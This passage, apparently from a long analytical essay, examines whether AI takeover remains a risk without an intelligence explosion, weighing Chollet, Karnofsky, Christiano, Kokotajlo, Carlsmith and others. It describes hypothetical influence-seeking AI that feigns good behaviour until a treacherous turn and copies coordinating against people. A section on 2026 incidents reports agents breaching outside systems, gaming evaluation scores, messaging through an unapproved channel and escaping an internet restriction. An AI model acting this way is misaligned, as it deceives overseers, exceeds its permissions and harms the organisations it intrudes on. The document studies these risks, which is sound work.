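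These two claims don't show that a real AI would turn against people. Bostrom's argument also requires that developers fail to give the AI suitable goals. Haste would make this failure more likely, but developers could fail even without haste, for example because they don't know how to check what goals a trained system has. Denying an explosion therefore weakens Bostrom's account of how an AI would win and how little time people would have, but not his account of why it might seek control.

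### An illustrative calculation

The effect of denying an explosion on the overall risk depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. Total risk is

> P(explosion) × P(takeover if there is one) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover without one)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening if there is an explosion. The total risk is then:

| Chance of an explosion | Total, if takeover without an explosion has a 0.1% chance | Total, if takeover without an explosion has a 5% chance |
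|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 9.5% |

For someone who gives an explosion a 2% chance, becoming certain that it won't happen would reduce the total risk by only about one percentage point, whichever of the two figures for takeover without an explosion is right. The difference between those two figures changes the total by almost five points. A sceptic about the explosion can dismiss takeover only by also believing that AI is very unlikely to take over without one, and that belief doesn't follow from denying the explosion.

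In the left-hand figures, a 2% chance of an explosion raises the total chance of takeover to more than one in a hundred, even when takeover without an explosion has a chance of only one in a thousand. Few people would ignore a risk that large in any other technology. To keep the total below one in a thousand, a sceptic would need to put the chance of an explosion below 0.2% and the chance of takeover without one below 0.1%. Chollet's word "implausibility" could easily describe a 2% chance, so the implausibility of an explosion isn't enough to show that the risk is low.

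However, the calculation treats the two parts of the risk as separate. Chollet might object that his reasons for denying an explosion are also reasons to think AI would be less dangerous without one. If a single mind can achieve little apart from its environment and civilisation, then a very intelligent AI would be weak everywhere, not just in a research laboratory. This is his best argument for getting from no explosion to low risk, but it relies on his premises about environment and culture, not on the absence of an explosion.

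Those are his weaker premises, because today's AI systems have absorbed much of human culture, and companies connect them to the internet and other software. His best-supported premise is that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. But bottlenecks limit how quickly AI improves, and we can infer little from them about what an AI of a given ability could do or would try to do.

### Intelligence and power

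Chollet mocks the idea that intelligence is a superpower and argues that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Both points are reasons to doubt an AI takeover however fast AI improves, so they don't depend on the absence of an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's article that "superpower" is a good description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also compared 2017 with 1517, using the example of an air conditioner. It compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then expands the gas, which cools it. Someone in 1517 who saw the design would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. A more capable mind might similarly use methods that people couldn't recognise as solutions even if they saw the plans.

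This is a good reason not to judge an AI's power by listing the attacks people can imagine. But it does not show how many other methods remain undiscovered, or that an AI could find them by thought alone. The person in 1517 lacked the results of five centuries of experiments, not only the intelligence of one inventor.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a stronger version of Chollet's point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that human power comes mostly from technology rather than biological intelligence. Because people will have AI among their tools, AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. That comparison is more favorable to people, provided the AI they rely on serves their interests.

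### Goals and autonomy

Chollet's main argument on Mindscape was that intelligence is a tool. He compared it to the ability to find a path, which doesn't include choosing the destination. To build something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, developers would have to give a machine its own senses, means of acting and values, and the power to set goals without supervision. Chollet thought such a machine would start to be dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent, and asked why anyone would want to build it.

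He had reasoned similarly about consciousness in the 2019 AI Podcast interview. He thought an intelligent system would not have consciousness or emotions unless someone implemented them.

His view of goals fits his definition of intelligence, which does not mention a system's goals. It also shows that human-level AI could be harmless. But to conclude that it will be harmless, he must assume that developers will leave out the other ingredients, and they have commercial reasons to include several of them.

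An assistant that asks for approval at every step saves its owner less time than one that works alone for a day. By 2026 companies were already selling AI agents that could work for hours. The ARC-AGI-3 games from Chollet's foundation also reward some of this independence, because an AI has to choose its own intermediate goals. The designers fix the final aim of each game, so this doesn't give the AI values. But the ability to explore an unfamiliar setting, form goals and act on them without help is a considerable part of what Chollet said a dangerous machine would need.

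Chollet also said that no machine was fully autonomous, if only because people have to supply its power and maintain it. This limits what a machine can do alone, but it gives less protection if people also depend on the machine too much to switch it off easily.

An AI also doesn't need goals "of its own" to do something its owner would forbid. Suppose a company tells an AI to win a contract, and the AI finds that reading a rival's emails would help. Nobody gave it the goal of breaking into the rival's computers, but it would have arrived at that goal by the kind of path-finding that Chollet considers harmless. Whether it went ahead would depend on how well its developers had taught it which paths to avoid.

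In the same interview, Chollet gave a reason to doubt that they could do this reliably. He said that developers of language models can't correct a whole category of errors at once. Companies employed thousands of people to write or correct answers, but each correction affected little beyond the query it addressed. If he is right, a model might behave dangerously, without anyone intending it, in a situation that nobody had thought to correct.

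He expected a truly intelligent system to be easier to correct. Someone would only have to explain why an answer was wrong, and the system would fix every similar case. That would greatly improve safety, but it assumes the system acts on the explanation. An AI with different aims could understand the correction perfectly and still not adopt it.

In 2019 Chollet had been less confident that choosing goals for AI was simple. When Fridman asked how hard it would be to build human values into algorithms, Chollet said it was a matter of designing the objective function, the formula that defines a system's goal. He expected this to become a growing concern as developers automated everything else, and perhaps a job in its own right. That answer fits poorly with the idea that AI becomes dangerous only when someone deliberately makes it so.

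### Waiting until AGI arrives

Another common reason for dismissing takeover is the view that institutions will adapt. Chollet made a limited version of this argument when he told Carroll that people would start to make meaningful progress on handling AGI once they started to have it, because they couldn't plan for something whose form they didn't know.

His denial of an explosion helps him most in his advice to wait. If AI stayed close to human level for many years, researchers could study real systems, learn from failures and change the rules. But waiting would be a serious mistake if human-level AI became far superhuman within months. So his advice depends on gradual progress after AGI arrives, though he didn't mention this when he gave it.

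His new date makes the advice harder to follow. In 2024 he could say that AGI was too remote and unfamiliar for planning to be useful. If AGI is only a few years away, some of the systems available to study now probably resemble it, and laws or international agreements may take longer than that to prepare.

The philosopher Toby Ord holds a similar view of takeoff but draws the opposite practical conclusion. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion. But he still finds an explosion credible, and he considers the possible acceleration one of the biggest issues in AI even if no explosion follows. He recommends preparing now, with a moratorium on superintelligence, a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, and moral norms against the most reckless research. Because he is unsure when AGI will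 come, he wants a mix of work that would be useful whether it arrives next year or after 2040. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at about one in ten over the following century.

### Do people who doubt an explosion agree about risk?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, is a good test because he expects even less disruption to economic growth than many other sceptics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he said that AGI was about a decade away and would blend into the economy's existing growth of roughly 2% a year. Computers and mobile phones changed how people live, but he could not locate the arrival of either on the curve of economic output. They improved step by step and spread slowly, and he expected the same of AI. In his view, the world has been in an intelligence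 explosion for decades, in the sense that automation has long fed further progress, and the curve already reflects this.

Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would replace labour. A new supply of artificial workers might affect growth more like a huge increase in population than like a better phone. He also pointed out that growth had risen before, during the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy saw no good reason to expect a sudden jump. Past growth supports him only if AI remains a tool that people have to operate, because no past technology could do everything a worker does.

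Yet Karpathy thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of both control and understanding, as society put AI systems everywhere and fewer people understood how they worked. He imagined many competing systems that slowly became more autonomous, some of which might go rogue while others fought them. All of this could happen while economic output kept growing at 2% a year.

Christiano also expects a slow takeoff and is seriously concerned about the risk, although his "slow" takeoff involves very rapid growth. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Later that year he gave a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build something as ambitious as a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around a star to collect its energy.

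Hanson thinks takeover by a single AI is very unlikely. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he argued that one system would have to find a way to improve itself far faster than other systems, do so without its owners noticing, and turn against them. He also expects human-level AI to take a long time. In 2012 he asked other AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and estimated from their answers that reaching human level would take another two to four centuries at past rates of progress.

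Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. They treat a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as a speculative risk. They also reject the idea that AGI is a useful milestone, so they don't share Chollet's forecast. Naam is clearly sceptical about an explosion, but his calculation of a weak feedback loop concerns the pace of research, so it doesn't make his view on takeover clear.

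| | Human-level AI soon? | Takeoff | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes, by the early 2030s | No explosion | Low |
| Hanson | **Not soon** | Gradual, with many companies advancing together | Low |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | **Not soon**: transformation takes decades, and AGI is a poor milestone | Gradual, at the pace of institutions | Speculative |
| Karpathy | **Not soon**: about ten years away in 2025 | Blends into 2% growth | Gradual loss of control is likely |
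| Christiano | Uncertain | Gradual at first, then very rapid growth | 22% in 2023 |
| Ord | Uncertain: from next year to after 2040 | An explosion is unlikely but credible | High enough for a moratorium on superintelligence |
| Naam | Unclear | No explosion at the current strength of feedback | Unclear |

These few well-known people aren't a representative sample, but they show that someone can doubt an explosion without believing the risk is low. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor also think it will be a long time before AI could replace people throughout the economy, which gives them another reason not to worry much now. Chollet gave up that reason when he moved his date earlier. His confidence now has to rest mainly on his claim that AI will have no dangerous goals unless someone deliberately builds them in.

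## Risk arguments that do not need an explosion

Between 2019 and 2025, several writers argued that AI could end up in control even if it improved gradually. Their arguments start from different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Outnumbered by copies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to Clearer Thinking, now works at Anthropic. On his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AI would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because it could outnumber them. His argument has four premises:

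1. Training a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so its developer can run a huge number of copies as soon as training ends.
2. The copies can earn money, rent more computers and learn to use them more efficiently, until their numbers and resources rival humanity's.
3. A population of that size, with the skills of highly paid people, could defeat humanity if its members worked together.
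4. The copies have goals that lead them to try.

Karnofsky argued for the first three and supposed the fourth, which he left for later posts. He supposed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

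His figures were for AI that arrives around 2036. For an earlier date, suppose that a cluster of computers spends 5 × 10²⁶ operations on training over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It performs

> 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Suppose also that the trained model needs 2 × 10¹² operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and that each copy works at 10 tokens a second. One copy then needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the cluster can run

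> 5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 million copies

Working day and night, these 3 million copies would put in as many hours as about 12 million people with 40-hour weeks.

The example assumes that the model is human-level and that the company uses the whole cluster to run it. It also assumes that the cluster runs copies as efficiently as it trained the model, which is optimistic. The figure of 2 × 10¹² operations is for a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, and it ignores the extra computation needed for long documents. The pace of 10 tokens a second is the most doubtful assumption, because an AI may have to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning where a person thinks for a moment. If it needed 1,000 tokens a second to keep up with a person, the cluster could run only 29,000 copies.

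Three million copies would be a very large workforce, but only about 0.06% of the world's working-age population. The argument therefore depends on how quickly their number grows. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate it does now, the same cluster could run 300 million copies after a little over three years, even if the doubling never got faster. If efficiency rose by the same fixed amount every six months, the linear pace Chollet expects, reaching 300 million would take about 50 years. Most of the growth would then have to come from buying more computers.

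The best reply is that the number of copies matters only if they cooperate against people. They would work for many owners with conflicting interests, and people could use some of them to watch the others. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power between companies would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate. In Rodriguez's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a 2025 interview, Kokotajlo added that the copies may include few independent minds. If up to five companies each run one to three leading models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

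Copies of the same model do not automatically share an aim. If two rival companies each tell a copy to win the same contract, the copies are opponents. They would have a reason to unite only if they cared about something beyond their assigned tasks, and Karnofsky's post doesn't show that they would.

### Targets that replace what people want

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control while companies and governments simply use AI to meet their targets. Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but not for goals that they can't, such as reducing crime itself.

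Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report 600 of them. One policy prevents a tenth of the crimes, which lowers the reports to 540. Another prevents no crimes but makes reporting so tedious that residents report only 400. A system that tries many policies and keeps the one with the fewest reports will choose the second.

Officials already make choices like this, but Christiano expected AI to make the problem worse because it can search through far more options. He thought people would manage for a while by noticing bad measures and improving them. Eventually the improvements would become too complicated for people to work out, so they would have AI design them and judge its work by another measure. Because many people would be getting richer, there would be disagreement about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

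Christiano's second worry was about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train a model by keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because good scores lead to wider use, so developers can't use scores to tell it apart from a system with the intended goal. Testing for good behaviour may even favour systems that are good at appearing well-behaved. Influence-seeking systems would cooperate at first, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, until society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off failures that people could not reverse.

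Christiano thought that faster progress would make all this worse, but he was "scared even if we have several years".

A good reply to the first worry is that people don't rely only on official measures. Residents notice burglaries whatever the police statistics show, and they can vote out the officials responsible. This protection is weaker where few people experience the result directly, for example when a regulator judges whether banks have become safer.

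On the second worry, Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He saw some reason for hope because developers change a model in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

### A lead that becomes decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might overpower all others without an intelligence explosion. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a nation 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equally decisive.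 Technology companies often have leads of that size, and a well-funded company could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. He estimated a chance of at least 30% that one project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it tried to.

The best reply is his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), where he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If the whole field becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 such ideas.

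Kokotajlo compared two AI projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Similarly, the leading project keeps its lead in time if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help both projects equally, that lead shrinks greatly. Anyone who expects a company to stay six months ahead while the field accelerates therefore has to explain why most of its progress would come from inside the company.

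That may be happening to some extent. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Anthropic withheld the details partly because they would help other companies go faster. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its progress depends on such secrets.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A company that gained control of its government through lobbying and other influence might not have to defeat it. But by then he found Christiano's second scenario the most plausible route to disaster.

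### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does not assume an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff, or that a single system would come to dominate the world. Other writers had often treated a very rapid takeoff as essential to the case for concern. Carlsmith estimates the probability of six premises by 2070, each given that the earlier ones are true.

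| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
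| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, but critics can use them to show exactly where they disagree. In claiming that someone would have to build the danger deliberately, Chollet is mostly denying the second and third premises. If the second premise had a probability of only 10%, the result would fall to about 0.6%. But companies already sell agents that plan and act for hours, so such a low figure is hard to defend.

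Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can produce a misleadingly low total. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%, so someone reluctant to go above 90% for any premise can't reach a high total. Eli Lifland made a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he argued that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid one particular catastrophe. Carlsmith accepted that his total was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also said it might be too high, because very specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Rohin Shah put in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he later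 raised to about 4%.

The argument is most open to challenge at the step from great damage to permanent loss of control. Damage of a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of the defeat of humanity. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI system seeking power would face the defences of its own time, including other AI systems. It would also need computers, money and perhaps laboratories or factories, which are hard to hide. And a system that outperforms every individual person may still be weaker than the best human organisations with the best technology. These are good reasons for doubt, but Carlsmith had already allowed for them when he gave this step a 40% probability.

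### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because these systems depend on people. About 60% of US output pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments also need them as taxpayers.

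Suppose AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human staff will lose business to competitors that use AI. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies respond less to what people want. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from these changes can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

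People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy of 100, and years later they receive 200 in an economy of 2,000. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen to a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

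The outcome is an AI takeover if the AI systems make the important decisions and no group of people can regain control of those decisions. If a few shareholders still decide what the systems do, power has instead passed to a small group of people.

The most direct reply is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may organise, vote for restrictions or fight. They may also react before AI has done much harm, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks a similar reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

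Resistance might well interrupt a smooth decline, but people would have to resist early, because a strike has little force against an employer who no longer needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a government that tried to protect jobs would face pressure from both wealthy companies and foreign competitors. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since he thinks social conflict may cause the most serious disruption.

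### The case for adapting as AI improves

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a hopeful conclusion from gradual progress. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a future they consider the median outcome, though they acknowledge they can't be certain of it. According to the critical review *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, each with its own timescale. Before an AI model that could run a power grid does so, someone has to build the product, test it, persuade a cautious operator to buy it and retrain the staff. At each stage people can find a flaw or refuse to go on.

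Without an intelligence explosion, people have several kinds of protection. Early systems fail visibly while the damage is still small, and developers can correct later ones. Defenders get better AI too, so an attacker who is slightly ahead doesn't automatically win. Legislators can write rules for harms that have happened, instead of guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs, so more people would supervise AI as it spreads.

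"AI as Normal Technology" argues that it is pointless to plan in detail for superintelligence now. It compares this to predicting electricity or computers at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, in a passage quoted by Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship. The paper recommends resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It argues that drastic measures to prevent superintelligence from escaping control could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

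They have refined the case since then. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "normal" did not mean trivial, and that institutions would have to react quickly to effects nobody could foresee. On how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks, Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* say, "We have work to do but we’re on track." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they answered a critic who accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but wanted governments to restrict what companies could release. They still preferred resilience, but this makes safety depend partly on investments that, they acknowledged, governments had been reluctant to make.

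The benefit of repeated correction depends on how much people learn each time. Suppose each generation of AI brings a 2% chance of a disaster that people fail to prevent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18%. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the chance in the next, the total stays below 4% however many generations there are.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect less learning than this. Developers may correct what a system does without correcting its goals. If they penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. Companies may also keep using systems they know are unsafe because their competitors do.

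He compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later. He concedes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would make a response more likely.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, describing the intruder as an autonomous AI system, and that OpenAI announced a few days later that its own models were responsible. At the end of the month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached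 three other organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April.

Both companies then paused some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then suspended much more of its work on its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

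These events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations in several ways. The warnings came while people could still stop the systems. OpenAI gave up training time it could have used to get ahead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes ordinary, sensible repairs, including stricter access controls and faster alerts. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that more than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to share security tools. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce occasionally.

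The details are less comforting. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, reported it to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. OpenAI had to identify the agents as its own. Some of Anthropic's incidents took about three months to become public. Whatever OpenAI changed after July did not prevent the September incident. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, saw a large blind spot in AI policy.

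Rival AI systems helped Hugging Face defend itself, but Platformer reports that the company could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the intruders and had to use Chinese ones. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about restrictions, because limits on what a model will do can also hinder defenders.

The incidents are not evidence of an attempted AI takeover. METR's investigation in August concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could shut down. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks for the evaluation, so the versions that customers use might have behaved differently.

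The incidents undermine Chollet's claim that danger has to be engineered deliberately. OpenAI weakened one safeguard on purpose but did not tell the agents to enter another company's systems. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. So agents can coordinate without permission when they share a task, although this doesn't show that systems from different companies would unite against people. In Carlsmith's terms, the incidents make it more likely that unintended power-seeking is hard to prevent, but they provide little evidence about whether it could grow until humanity lost control.

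The pauses show that a company can stop when it is alarmed, but not that an entire industry would, especially if the danger were less obvious and a longer pause meant losing customers to a competitor.

### What a near date changes

An early date for human-level AI adds almost no support to Kokotajlo's argument by itself. Without a large acceleration, a lead would have to last about 30 years to be decisive by his own comparison, and no AI company has a lead that long.

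The early arrival of human-level AI would have mixed effects on the argument from numbers. Companies would have less computing power, so they could run fewer copies at first. Karnofsky noted that a later date would only increase his figures. But the first copies would meet weaker defences, and their numbers could grow quickly as companies bought more computers.

If human-level AI arrives soon, the arguments of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues become stronger, because people would have fewer years to find better measures and to decide how to share income and power. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that adoption will still take decades. That answer is less convincing for human-level AI in Chollet's sense, because much of the delay in adopting a new technology comes from reorganizing work around it, and an AI that learned a job as easily as a new employee would require less reorganization.

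Accepting near-term human-level AI strengthens Carlsmith's argument the most. If the AI he describes is certain to arrive, his first premise rises from 65% to 100%, and his overall risk estimate rises from about 5% to 8% if nothing else changes. But his other figures would probably change too. When he estimated how hard it would be to build systems that don't seek power, he took into account that researchers would have 50 years to work on the problem, whereas they would have about four to seven years if Chollet's last known date is right.

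Kokotajlo does expect an explosion. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he proposes about a decade of slower, more transparent development instead. Kokotajlo thinks governments and companies would have to bring about the gradual progress that Chollet expects to happen by itself.
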